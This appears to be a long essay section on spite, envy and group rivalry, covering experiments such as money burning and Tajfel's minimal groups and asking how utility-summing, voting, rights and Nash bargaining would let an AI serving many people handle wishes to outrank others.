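The most careful attempt to separate the motives for destroying other people's money found little evidence of spite. In *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025) gave 300 Czech and Slovak students 60 crowns each and let them destroy 30 of a partner's crowns at no cost to themselves. Each student said what they would do if the partner had burned their money and if the partner had not. They also said whether, when given only 30 crowns, they would burn half of the 60 belonging to someone who could not burn any money.

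| Pattern | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Never burned | 45.3% |
| Burned only in return for burning | 45% |
| Burned in return, and also to equalise | 6% |
| Always burned | 1.7% |
| Inconsistent | 2% |

In an experiment by Staněk and colleagues, students could get ahead of a partner at no cost by burning the partner's money. A student who did this would finish with 60 crowns to the partner's 30 if the partner burned nothing, but hardly any students did it consistently. The experiment also failed to replicate an earlier finding that people burn more when the victim can't tell whether a person or bad luck took the money, though it had a 93% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

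These students may still have wanted to be ahead. Many runners want to win a race but wouldn't trip a rival to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "decent envier", who would not deprive a rival of what he envies, even in secret, but whose pain tends to go away if the rival happens to lose it. Such a person would appear peaceful in a burning experiment, but he would still be disappointed if an AI that served him made his rival richer.

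Burning also varies widely from place to place. The short Edge essay *Antisocial Preferences* describes a study by Sebastian Prediger and colleagues of livestock herders in southern Namibia, in which 40% of those from poor grazing land burned a partner's money, compared with about 23% of those from better land. The essay attributes this to spite brought on by scarcity. Given the Czech result, it is at least as plausible that herders on poor land had more reason to expect harm from others. *Spite and Development* found spiteful choices surprisingly widespread in experiments in Uttar Pradesh, one of the least developed parts of India, so the 1.7% figure should not be generalized to humanity.

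In their literature review *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2023) use one model for both dislike of being behind and liking for being ahead. A person who has less than someone else values outcomes at (1 − α) times their own money plus α times the other's, and a person who has more uses β in place of α. If both numbers are negative, the person is spiteful and always wants the other to have less. If α is negative and β is positive, the person dislikes inequality in either direction.

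Fehr and Charness report a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi that pooled 297 estimates from 41 articles. In experiments where one person decides how to divide money, the average weight people put on a richer person's payoff (α) was −0.266, and the average weight they put on a poorer person's payoff (β) was 0.387. Someone with these weights would pay up to 21 cents to take a dollar away from a richer person and up to 63 cents to give a dollar to a poorer one. In games where people could see each other as opponents, the figures were 42 cents and 27 cents. Competition made people harsher towards those above them and less generous to those below, but on average they still did not want to increase their lead.

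Individuals differ widely around these averages. In one experiment by Charness and Matthew Rabin, students received 400 units either way and chose whether another person got 400 or 750. Of these students, 69% chose 750, so most would not reduce someone else's payoff for the sake of equality.

How much conflict to expect depends partly on whether people hate having less than others or love having more. Solnick and Hemenway's questions and the Costa Rican ones don't distinguish between the two, because both kinds of people would choose the society where others are poorer. Equal incomes would satisfy everyone who only hates having less. The experiments with money suggest that these people outnumber those who love having more, at least when the stakes are small and the other person is a stranger.

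### Preferring a lead to a gain

Rivalry can appear even between meaningless groups. Around 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel showed 48 Bristol schoolboys, aged 14 and 15, slides of paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. He told each boy which painter he had preferred, but had actually assigned the boys to groups at random. Each boy then divided points, worth a tenth of a penny each, between two other boys. He knew their groups but not their names, and could not give himself anything.

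One of the tables the boys used had thirteen pairs of numbers. These are five of them.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy in own group | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Boy in other group | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Own group's lead | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Total | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 44 |

Each step to the right in the full table gives one more point to the boy's own group and two more to the other group. A boy who wanted the most points for his own group, or for both groups combined, would choose 19 and 25. A boy who wanted fairness would choose 13 and 13. A boy who wanted his group to win by as much as possible would choose 7 and 1, although his group would then get 12 fewer points than it could have.

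The boys' choices tended to fall between an equal split and the largest lead for their own group. They cared about fairness enough to avoid the extreme, but many accepted fewer points for their own group to keep it ahead of the other. One possible explanation is that people want their group to win for its own sake, since the boys had no earlier quarrel and could not pay themselves.

Many later experiments have also found favouritism towards arbitrary groups, but Tajfel's explanation of it remains in dispute. The boys in his experiments might have favoured their own group because they expected its members to favour them in return. David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues tested this in 1993 by promising some participants a fixed payment that nobody else's choices could change. Those participants had nothing to gain from their group and did not favour it. A 2014 meta-analysis of cooperation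 experiments by Daniel Balliet and colleagues found that people still favoured their own group when their payoffs did not depend on each other, but by 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 when the payoffs did. Reciprocity does not obviously explain this small remaining preference. People showed favouritism mostly by treating insiders well, and there was little sign that they wanted to harm outsiders.

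An experiment in Israel by Nir Halevy and colleagues (2008) tested more directly whether people would choose to help insiders or harm outsiders. Players in teams of three could keep their money, pay into a fund that helped their team, or pay into a second fund that helped their team equally but also took money from a rival team. A player who wanted the largest lead for the team would have used the second fund, but most of the money players contributed went to the first. Tajfel's table had no option that helped a boy's own group without affecting the other, because each extra point for his group also gave the other group two.

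Students dividing small sums may behave differently from citizens thinking about their country. Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim studied loyalty to country in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), a survey experiment on a sample of the American population. They described trade policies to respondents and randomly varied whether Americans, people in the partner country, or both would gain or lose. Respondents gave more weight to Americans than to foreigners, especially if they thought Americans were more deserving. But some respondents, those who saw trade as a competition between nations, preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner over one that helped both countries.

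Putting one's own country first does not explain this last result. Suppose Denmark gains 10 under either of two policies, while Sweden gains 10 under the first and loses 10 under the second. A Dane who cares only about Danes is indifferent between them, and one who cares even slightly about Swedes prefers the first. A Dane who chooses the second must want Sweden to be behind or believe that the lead will benefit Denmark later, for example by making it more secure. The survey answers don't show which reason respondents had. Respondents also gave up nothing by answering, so Mutz and Kim's finding is better evidence that some people would like another country to lose than of how much they would give up to make that happen.

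### Wanting others to lose, and believing that they must

People who oppose gains for another group may simply believe that those gains will leave them worse off. Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva studied this belief in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (2023), a survey of 20,400 US residents. They asked, for example, whether one ethnic group usually becomes richer at the expense of others, and whether one country's gain from trade usually means a loss for its partner. People who saw one of these relationships as zero-sum tended to see the others that way too.

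People in both American parties held zero-sum beliefs. Those who did were more likely to support redistribution from rich to poor and affirmative action, which the left favours, and also stricter limits on immigration, which the right favours. People were less likely to think this way if their parents and grandparents had risen economically or if they had immigrant ancestors, and more likely if their ancestors had been enslaved. Slavery enriched some people at the expense of others, so the descendants' belief may partly reflect what happened to their families.

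Wanting one's group to win is different from holding a zero-sum belief, which is a belief about what outcomes are possible. Suppose Ben opposes a trade agreement because he thinks Sweden can gain only if Denmark loses. If an AI could convince him that both countries would gain, he would have no reason left to oppose it. But if he wants Denmark to be ahead of Sweden, the same evidence could make him oppose the agreement more strongly, because he would learn that Sweden would benefit.

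The survey measured what people believe, so it can't show how many of them would react in the second way. Experiments that state all the results in advance give better evidence. Tajfel's boys could read both numbers before choosing, and Mutz and Kim told respondents who would gain and who would lose. Some rivalry remained. In Mutz and Kim's study, though, it was strongest among people who saw trade as a competition, so the belief and the preference probably often go together, and some respondents may not have believed that a partner's gain would be harmless.

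Some zero-sum beliefs are correct. Tyssedal describes ten candidates competing for three jobs. They are right to think that one person's success lowers the others' chances, and an AI that talked them out of this belief would be misleading them.

### What a general rise in income would be worth

If the Costa Rican estimates for individuals held generally, an AI that raised everyone's income by $100 would benefit each person, on average, about as much as a $60 raise that they alone received. Getting richer would therefore still make a society with these preferences much better off.

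The students were sharply divided. For the 44% who cared least about relative standing, the general rise would be worth more than $87, and for the 31% who always chose the poorer society, it would be worth less than $17. Some students surely answered by rule of thumb, and the two extreme groups are probably smaller in real life. But an AI that assumed everyone cared about relative standing to the average degree would misjudge most of the people it served.

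What the AI provided would also matter. By the same estimates, better housing for everyone would keep about 49% of the value it would have for one person alone, and more vacation would keep about 64%. In Sweden, more leisure for everyone might lose none of its value. By contrast, improving everyone's looks would leave their ranking in attractiveness unchanged, and Solnick and Hemenway's respondents seemed to care a great deal about where they ranked.

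The strength of people's desire for group victory is harder to measure. A boy who moved one step to the left in Tajfel's full table gave up one point for his own group to increase its lead by one point, but each point was worth only a tenth of a penny. Choices over such small sums are not a safe basis for estimating how much income a Dane would give up to keep Denmark ahead of Sweden, or how many Danes would give up any.

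## What sums and votes do with wishes to rank higher

Even if an AI knew exactly how much Ana and Ben each wanted to outrank the other, it would still need a rule for combining their wishes. If it adds up utilities, the wishes about rank can cancel out, leaving it free to make everybody richer. But this depends on several conditions, and if they don't hold, the AI may have a reason to make somebody poorer. Voting on who should rank first produces a cycle of majorities, in which each option loses to another.

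### The argument for adding utilities

Besides his impartial observer, John Harsanyi had another argument for adding utilities, the aggregation theorem of 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it almost without mathematics. The theorem is about prospects, which are options whose outcomes may be uncertain, and it has three premises. Each person's preferences between prospects meet the conditions for expected utility. The ranking that the AI follows on everyone's behalf meets them too. And the AI respects unanimity: if everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, the AI ranks it at least as high, and if somebody also prefers it, the AI ranks it higher. It follows that the AI must rank prospects by a weighted sum,

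W = w1U1 + w2U2 + … + wnUn

where U1 is the first person's utility, w1 is a positive number that serves as that person's weight, and so on. (Harsanyi's original premise was weaker. It required the AI to be indifferent only when everyone else was, which left room for negative weights.)

A coin toss shows why the AI has to add. Suppose Ana wants a boat and Ben wants a piano. In one prospect, heads gives both of them what they want and tails gives them nothing. In the other, heads gives Ana her boat and tails gives Ben his piano. Each has an even chance of getting their gift either way, so neither minds which prospect they face, and the AI must then be indifferent as well. If it values the outcome with no gifts at 0, it has to value the two gifts together at the value of the boat alone plus the value of the piano alone.

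This proof uses an outcome in which both people get what they want, and no such outcome exists if Ana and Ben each want to be richer than the other. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk acknowledge that the argument assumes people's outcomes can be freely recombined. They think this is harmless because ethical theory can consider situations that are merely logically possible, but it is logically impossible for each of two people to be richer than the other. The theorem still holds, since other proofs do without the assumption, but the weights are then no longer unique. If Ben's utility is Ana's with the sign reversed, W is (w1 − w2) times Ana's utility, so weights of 0.8 and 0.2 produce the same ranking as weights of 0.7 and 0.1.

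The theorem doesn't determine whose weight should be larger. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. They write about what is good for people. An AI that serves preferences needs Harsanyi's version, which is about what people prefer. The AI also has to find a common scale for those preferences before equal weights mean anything.

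### How wishes about rank cancel

Suppose each person's utility is their own consumption plus a times the gap between it and the average consumption of everyone else:

Ui = ci + a(ci − mi)

Here ci is what person i consumes and mi is the average consumption of the others. The number a measures how much people care about the gap between the two, and the degree of positionality is a/(1 + a), or one half when a is 1.

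Let C be the total consumption of all n people. The others' average is mi = (C − ci)/(n − 1). Adding these averages over everybody gives

(nC − C)/(n − 1) = C

The sum of everyone's own consumption is also C, so the gaps add up to C − C = 0. Whatever the value of a, the sum of utilities with equal weights is simply

W = C

The table shows an example with a equal to 1.

| | Consumption | Average of the others | Gap | Utility |
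|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Ben | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Carla | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 12 | | 0 | 12 |

When Ana gets another unit, she moves ahead of Ben and Carla, and their combined losses from falling behind equal her gain from being ahead. With the Costa Rican students' average degree of 0.40, a is two thirds. A private raise of $100 is then worth about $167 to Ana and costs other people about $67 in total, so the net gain is $100.

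The AI therefore maximises total consumption, just as it would if nobody cared about rank. It is indifferent to whether Ana and Ben swap places. A poor person usually gets more out of an extra dollar than a rich one does. If the AI accounts for this, it maximises the total value people get from their own consumption, but the gaps still cancel, so wishes to rank higher don't affect what it does.

### When they do not cancel

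This result needs equal weights. Suppose there are only two people, Ana and Ben, with an a of 1, and the AI gives Ana a weight of 0.8 and Ben a weight of 0.2. With c1 as Ana's consumption and c2 as Ben's,

W = 0.8(2c1 − c2) + 0.2(2c2 − c1) = 1.4c1 − 0.4c2

Ben's consumption now lowers W, so the AI could raise W by destroying some of his property. If neither of them cared about rank, the same weights would give W = 0.8c1 + 0.2c2. The AI would still favour Ana, but it would also make Ben richer whenever it could do so without making Ana poorer.

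In the two-person case, the AI benefits from Ben's poverty when his weight, as a fraction of Ana's, is below the degree of positionality. At a degree of 0.40, this happens when Ben has less than 40% of Ana's weight. At 0.99, it happens even when he has 98%, so the AI has to balance the two sides more exactly as the rivalry intensifies.

Unequal weights could easily arise by accident, because there is no agreed way to put different people's utilities on one scale. One proposal is to rescale everyone's utilities so that they have the same variance across the available options. Suppose the options are all possible rankings of 100 people. Ana cares only about coming first, which she does in 1% of the rankings, and Ben cares only about being in the top half, which he is in 50% of them. Rescaling both to a variance of 1 makes Ana's wish worth about 10 units and Ben's worth 2. Her wish counts about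 five times as much as his because fewer rankings satisfy it, whether or not she wants it more.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes an extreme case, in which a man gives the highest utility to one option and the lowest to all the rest. A powerful AI would have so many options that, after rescaling, his preference for that one would outweigh the opposition of billions of ordinary people.

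People also differ in how much they care about rank, as the Costa Rican students did. Suppose Ana has an a of 1 and Ben has an a of 0. With equal weights, the sum is (2c1 − c2) + c2 = 2c1. Ben's consumption doesn't affect it, so the AI would give everything to Ana. If Ana's utilities are halved, so that an extra unit of her own consumption is worth as much to her as his is to him, the sum becomes c1 + 0.5c2. Ben's consumption would still count half as much as hers, because only she minds the other's consumption. In a larger group on the original scale, the weight on each person's consumption is 1 plus their own a minus the average a of the others. An AI that relied on what people told it would therefore give them a reason to exaggerate how much they minded being behind.

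The cancellation also requires people to compare themselves with one another evenly. Suppose one rich person compares himself with nobody, but 1,000 people each lose 0.01 units of utility for every unit he consumes. Each unit gives him 1 unit of utility and reduces the others' total by 10, so it changes the sum by 1 − 10 = −9. Although each of the thousand barely minds his wealth, an AI that added up everyone's utility could increase the sum by destroying it. If there were fewer than 100 such people, making him richer would increase the sum. The arithmetic would be the same if the thousand people resented a foreigner or a celebrity.

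Group victory has a similar problem, because groups differ in size. There are about 6 million Danes and 10.6 million Swedes. If each person valued their own side's victory at 1 and its defeat at −1, a Swedish victory would be worth 4.6 million in total and a Danish victory −4.6 million. An AI that maximized the sum would back Sweden unless Danes cared more than Swedes by a factor of about 1.8.

Finally, the result depends on each step ahead pleasing people as much as each step behind hurts them. David Card's experiment with university pay suggested that being behind hurts more than being ahead pleases. Suppose that being behind lowers Ana's or Ben's utility by one unit per unit of the gap, and being ahead adds nothing. The sum is then total consumption minus the gap. The AI would rather give them 10 each than give one of them 16 and the other 8, although the unequal split provides four more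 units. If instead being ahead added one unit of utility per unit of the gap and being behind had no effect, the sum would be total consumption plus the gap, and the AI would choose 20 and 0 over 10 and 10.

Measuring standing by ratios instead of differences can have the same effect. Suppose Ana and Ben each care about their own consumption divided by the other's. If they have 2 units each, both ratios are 1 and the sum is 2. If one has 3 units and the other 1, the ratios are 3 and a third, and the sum rises to 3.33. An AI adding these up would widen the gap. If it took the logarithm of each ratio first, the two logarithms would cancel again. The Costa Rican researchers fitted both a difference and a ratio version to the same answers. Their questions involved no gambles, so the answers could not be used to tell whether to take logarithms either. A developer who took utilities from such a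 survey would have to choose among formulas that fit it about equally well but would lead the AI to treat inequality very differently.

If people care about their places in a ranking rather than the gaps between them, and each place is worth the same to everyone, the sum is the same whoever comes first. If Ana values first place more than Ben does, an AI that maximizes the sum should give it to her. If the AI can also arrange a tie, it has to compare the pleasure of winning with the pain of losing. As Mongin showed in his objection to Harsanyi, different observers may make that comparison differently.

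### Voting on who comes first

A vote requires no common scale. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla care only about their own places and have to choose between three orders.

| Order | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Ben, Carla, Ana | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Carla, Ana, Ben | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

If the current order is Ana, Ben, Carla, then Ben and Carla will outvote Ana to change it to Ben, Carla, Ana, because each of them moves up a place. For the same reason, Carla and Ana will then outvote Ben to change it to Carla, Ana, Ben, and Ana and Ben will outvote Carla to restore the original order.

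The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century. In an ordinary election they need an unlucky mix of opinions, but here any three people who each want to rank as high as possible will produce a cycle. If the votes are taken in sequence, whoever sets the agenda can decide the result. Carla can get the order she heads by having it voted on last, against the order Ben, Carla, Ana.

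The majorities grow in larger groups. Suppose 100 courtiers vote on their order of precedence. Someone proposes moving the first courtier to the bottom and everybody else up one place, and the motion passes by 99 votes to 1. The same motion then passes against the new leader. After 100 such votes, the original order returns. If each change costs every courtier 1% of their wealth, and each thinks a higher place is worth that much, they all end up with about 37% of what they had. Courtiers who looked far enough ahead would reject the first motion, but if they didn't, requiring a 90% majority would not prevent the loss.

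Majority votes can also go in circles when three selfish people divide a cake, with each division losing to another, even if none of them cares about rank. But all three would vote for a larger cake divided in the same proportions, which a richer society can offer them. Greater wealth can't satisfy everyone's wish to rank higher in this way, because every ranking has the same number of first places.

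Some voting rules can break a cycle by using more information than which option wins each pairwise vote. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters prefer A to B by 12 votes to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. A rule called ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority and ranks the options B, C, A. The Borda count ranks them C, B, A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, ranks them A, B, C.

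These rules all depend on some unevenness in the votes, and the contest between Ana, Ben and Carla has none. Every majority is 2–1, and each order is one person's favourite, another's second choice and the third person's last. Any rule that treats the voters alike and the options alike therefore has to declare a tie. Like adding utilities with equal weights, voting doesn't settle who should come first.

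### What Arrow's theorem adds

Condorcet's cycle underlies the best-known result in social choice theory, which Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He required a rule to work for any set of individual rankings and to produce a complete, consistent ranking with no cycles. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B. The collective ranking of A and B must also depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that the only rules meeting these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail.

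Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson that a rule based on rankings should let the choice between A and B depend partly on how people rank other options. The theorem does not apply to adding up utilities, because that method uses information about how strongly people feel.

Pure rivalry is an easy case by Arrow's standards. A rule that declares every order of Ana, Ben and Carla tied is consistent, has no dictator and overrides no unanimous preference, since the three never all prefer one order to another. Arrow's theorem becomes a problem for an AI when the same rule also has to handle everything else people care about, such as where to build a hospital.

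When two groups of unequal size compete, there is no cycle. Many voting rules meet the Condorcet criterion, which requires them to choose any option that beats every other in a one-to-one vote. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a powerful AI that follows such a rule on behalf of a population in which 51% agree about everything and have a mild wish to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. The AI would have to do it, even if the minority were desperate to prevent it. In ordinary politics, a lukewarm majority might give up such a plan because it could lead to civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI could remove that risk.

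Adding utilities would protect the minority in this example. If each of 51 people gained 1 unit from the cruelty and each of 49 lost 100, the sum would be −4,849. But that protection depends on finding the right scale for comparing people's gains and losses, and it would disappear if the majority were large enough or the harm small enough.

### Giving each person a private sphere

Liberals have long argued that some matters shouldn't be decided collectively. Amartya Sen formalized this idea in 1970. *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) explains that, in his version, a person with a right is decisive between at least two outcomes that differ only in some private matter of hers. If she prefers one of them, society must not choose the other while the one she prefers is available. Ana's choice of shirt looks like a good example.

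In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard found that rights of this kind can conflict. *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) illustrates this with two people who each own a white shirt and a blue one. Ana is a conformist who wants to wear the same colour as Ben, and Ben is a nonconformist who wants to wear a different colour.

| Ana wears | Ben wears | Who would rather have changed |
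|---|---|---|
| White | White | Ben |
| White | Blue | Ana |
| Blue | Blue | Ben |
| Blue | White | Ana |

In every row, someone prefers the outcome they could reach by changing only their own shirt, so no outcome respects both people's rights. Each person controls one shirt but cares about how the two shirts compare, which neither controls alone. Fashion often works this way, when people at the top adopt a new style to stand apart and those below copy it. Income raises the same difficulty, because an AI could give Ana full control over how much she earns, but her place relative to Ben would still depend on what he earned.

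Peleg proves that no procedure has a stable outcome if it gives each person control of their own shirt and nothing more. If Ben chose after seeing Ana's shirt, he could always differ from her, but he would then control whether they matched as well as what he wore. An AI advising both of them could settle the contest just by telling one what the other was about to wear.

Peleg points out that game theorists do not regard this as a paradox, because Ana and Ben can randomise. If each tosses a coin to choose a shirt, neither can do better by choosing another way, and they match half the time. Where lotteries are impossible, Peleg suggests changing the distribution of rights.

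In *Nash Consistent Representation of Constitutions*, Peleg, Peters and Storcken (2001) studied how to assign rights so that there is always a stable outcome. According to a later survey, *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms* (2017), this requires individual rights to be weak, meaning that each excludes only a few outcomes. The right to choose one's own shirt excludes two of the four outcomes, which is too many.

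The survey also describes a voting procedure that starts with one more option than there are voters, and each person strikes out the remaining option they like least. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla use it on the three orders in their cycle plus a three-way tie. Each strikes out the order in which they would come last, leaving only the tie. No group of them could vote differently and get an outcome that all its members preferred. This result is attractive for people who mainly hate being last. The procedure does less for people who love winning, since whoever would come last in the order they want can block it, and it is no use if a tie is impossible.

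Gibbard's conflict arises between rights alone. Sen's own paradox, usually called the liberal paradox, is that rights can conflict with unanimity even when they don't conflict with each other. He imagined a prude, a lewd man and a single copy of a book. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man most wants the prude to have to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. Each has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book or nobody does. The prude's right ranks "nobody reads it" above "the prude reads it", and the lewd man's right ranks "the lewd man reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so the ranking is circular.

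Sen proved that if at least two people each have such a right, no rule can respect unanimity and avoid cycles for every possible set of preferences. Rivals who want to outrank each other can easily run into this conflict. Suppose Ana and Ben each decide whether to work overtime, and each most wants to outwork the other and least wants to be outworked. Each does better by working overtime, whatever the other does. If both exercise their right, they both work late and neither gets ahead, although both would prefer that they both went home.

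Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, argue that such cycles have less to do with liberty than with people harming each other. They say a choice imposes a strong negative externality on someone if that person ranks the chosen option at least two places below the alternative. For example, when the lewd man reads the book instead of leaving it unread, the prude gets his third choice instead of his first. They prove that in every cycle of Sen's kind, each person suffers at least one such harm. The cycles disappear if people may decide only when they impose no such harm on anyone.

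This remedy would work better for nuisances such as loud music than for rivalry. If Ben minds being outranked, almost anything that puts Ana ahead could count as a strong negative externality, and he could veto her new car. The test also depends on which options are listed. Adding a moderately priced car that Ben ranks between Ana's old car and the new one could turn a weak objection into a strong one. Saari and Petron also support Sen's suggestion that liberty may ultimately depend on people learning to respect each other's personal choices. An AI would then need some way to handle people who had not learned to respect those choices.

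### Whether cancellation solves the problem

When the relative terms cancel, the AI has arguably solved the problem fairly. It has counted Ana's wish to be ahead of Ben in full, without calling it unworthy, and has counted Ben's opposite wish just as fully. Someone acting for both of them should not take sides, and can instead work on things they both want, such as better medicine. Impartiality also requires the AI to be indifferent between two worlds that differ only in whether Ana or Ben is better off.

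One can also say that the AI merely ignores who comes first. Suppose it can give Ana and Ben either 20 units each or 31 to Ana and 10 to Ben. With an a of 1, the unequal split raises Ana's utility from 20 to 52 and lowers Ben's from 20 to −11. The sum rises from 40 to 41, so the AI chooses it. Ben loses badly because Ana can use resources slightly more productively. His misery at being behind doesn't affect the decision because her pleasure at being ahead offsets it.

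Letting Ana's and Ben's wishes to come first cancel out is a reasonable answer to the question of whose side the AI should take. But one of them will often still come first, and whatever else the AI is maximising will decide which. If everything else is equal, tossing a coin for first place seems fairer than giving it to Ana. Under Harsanyi's premises, the AI has no reason to toss one, because it values Ana's victory and Ben's victory equally, so an even chance of each is worth exactly the same as either. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967 and rejected one of the conditions for expected utility because of it. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that people may care about having a fair chance, which Ana and Ben can both have, as well as about winning, and that the AI should include this in their utilities.

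## How rivalry narrows the room for bargains

Adding utilities or taking a vote can put Ana first without Ben's consent, but a bargain needs his agreement. He could therefore refuse the split that adding utilities would choose, which gives her 31 units and him 10. But if both care about being ahead, each will also refuse offers that would have made them richer, and the more they care, the fewer divisions they can agree on.

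### Dividing ten units

Suppose Ana and Ben have 10 units to divide and neither gets anything if talks fail. Each values a division at their own share minus b times the other's share. (With only two people, b is the same as the degree of positionality.) If Ana gets x, she accepts when

x − b(10 − x) ≥ 0

which means that x must be at least 10b/(1 + b). Ben has the same minimum, so Ana's share can be at most 10/(1 + b).

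| b | Least Ana accepts | Most Ben lets her have | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.86 | 7.14 | 4.29 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 5.26 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Ana and Ben still have plenty to negotiate over when b is 0.4, the average among the Costa Rican students, but very little when it is 0.9. When b is 1, they can agree only on an equal split, which is worth no more to them than walking away with nothing. If b were above 1, they would reject every division.

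A narrow range matters because real goods often can't be divided. Suppose the 10 units are a house worth 6 and a boat worth 4. If b is 0.5, whoever is offered the boat accepts it, since 4 is above the minimum of 3.33. If b is 0.9, that person refuses the boat because they would rather both people had nothing.

### When every outcome is efficient

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no Pareto improvement is available, meaning no change that somebody prefers and nobody disprefers. Economists usually treat this as a modest test that rules out plain waste, but when b is 1 it rules out nothing, because anything that pleases Ana displeases Ben equally. Giving her all 10 units, giving them 5 each and destroying all 10 are all efficient. An AI that acted only on unanimous preferences would have no reason to choose any of these over the others.

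When b is below 1, Ana and Ben agree that burning the units is a waste, but they both approve of a gain only if it is split evenly enough. For every dollar Ana gains, Ben must gain at least b dollars, or he would prefer that neither of them had gained. If b is 0.9, an invention that made Ana $1,000 richer and Ben $800 richer would leave Ben worse off by his own standards, because he would need at least $900.

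### Where in the range a bargain falls

The best-known rule for choosing among acceptable bargains is the mathematician John Nash's. It selects the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point,

(UA − DA) × (UB − DB)

where UA is Ana's utility from the bargain, DA is her utility if talks fail, and UB and DB are the same for Ben. The rule needs no common scale. Doubling all of Ana's utilities doubles the product for every option, so the same option still comes out on top. This is a real advantage over adding utilities, but the disagreement point now does much of the work. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out, a party that stands to gain little from agreement has a stronger bargaining position.

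Suppose Ana would keep 4 of the 10 units if talks failed and Ben would have none. Agreement then frees 6 more units, which the Nash solution splits equally, so Ana ends up with 7. If neither cared about rank, both would accept any split that gave Ana between 4 and 10. That range narrows to 6 to 8 when b is 0.5, and to about 6.84 to 7.16 when b is 0.9. Equal rivalry leaves the Nash solution at 7, but strong rivalry rules out almost every other split, so whoever sets the disagreement point largely determines the outcome.

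Unequal rivalry does shift the split. If the disagreement point is again nothing for either, and Ana has a b of 0.5 while Ben cares only about his own share, she refuses anything below 3.33 and he accepts anything. The Nash solution then gives her 6.67. If her b were 1, she would get 7.5. Ben gets less because he isn't envious, so this rule, like adding utilities, gives him a reason to pretend that he is.

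### A victory that cannot be divided

Two rivals can't settle a contest for a single title by sharing it. Suppose Ana and Ben each value winning at 1 and losing at 0, and an AI can hold a lottery in which Ana wins with probability p. Compared with losing, Ana's expected gain is p and Ben's is 1 − p, and the product of their gains is largest when p is one half.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a general version for a person torn between moral theories, and the same mathematics applies to bargains between people. When two parties want opposite things and the rule measures gains from each one's worst outcome, the Nash solution is a lottery in which each side's chance of getting its way equals its share of the total weight. If every Dane and every Swede counts equally, Denmark gets a 36% chance of victory over Sweden, whereas adding utilities gave it none.

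People can often fight instead of holding a lottery. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why states fight, given that war destroys things both sides could have kept. In his example, two parties are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them between $30 and $70. The same reasoning applies to a title. If Ana would win a fight 80% of the time, and fighting would do her and her rival each harm equal to a tenth of what winning is worth to them, both prefer a lottery that gives her between a 70% and a 90% chance.

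Fearon's parties care only about their own money. If each subtracts half of the other's money from its own, the range of splits that both would accept over war shrinks to between $43.33 and $56.67. If each subtracts all of it (b = 1), only the even split is left, and both are indifferent between that and war. They then care only about the gap between them, which doesn't change in a war that costs each side $20.

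Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible. States can pay each other, link one issue to another, draw lots or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. But he admits that such schemes often fail in practice. A quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War, and probably nobody suggested that the two candidates take turns, because the public would not have accepted it. He also notes that rulers traded land more easily before the age of nationalism, which is discouraging because nationalism is one of the most common sources of group-victory preferences.

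A lottery works only if the loser abides by the draw, and the loser has a strong incentive not to, though a powerful AI might be able to enforce the result. Each side's odds must also be at least as good as its prospects without a deal, so a party that expects to win a fight easily won't accept a coin toss.

Taking turns works if people value each period of being on top separately and the side that goes first cannot use its turn to cancel the other's. Two towns, for example, can host a festival in alternate years. Rivals cannot take turns at being first to the Moon, because only one of them can be first, and a party that wants to rule permanently gets little from ruling every other year.

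A side payment works if one side wants the victory more than the other. Suppose the title is worth 6 units of money to Ana and 2 to Ben. A coin toss is then worth 3 to her and 1 to him. If she takes the title and pays him 2, she ends up with 4 and he ends up with 2, so both do better than with the toss. If the title were worth 6 to each of them, no payment could improve on the toss for both. If the title is "the richer of the two", every unit Ana pays Ben shortens her lead by two.

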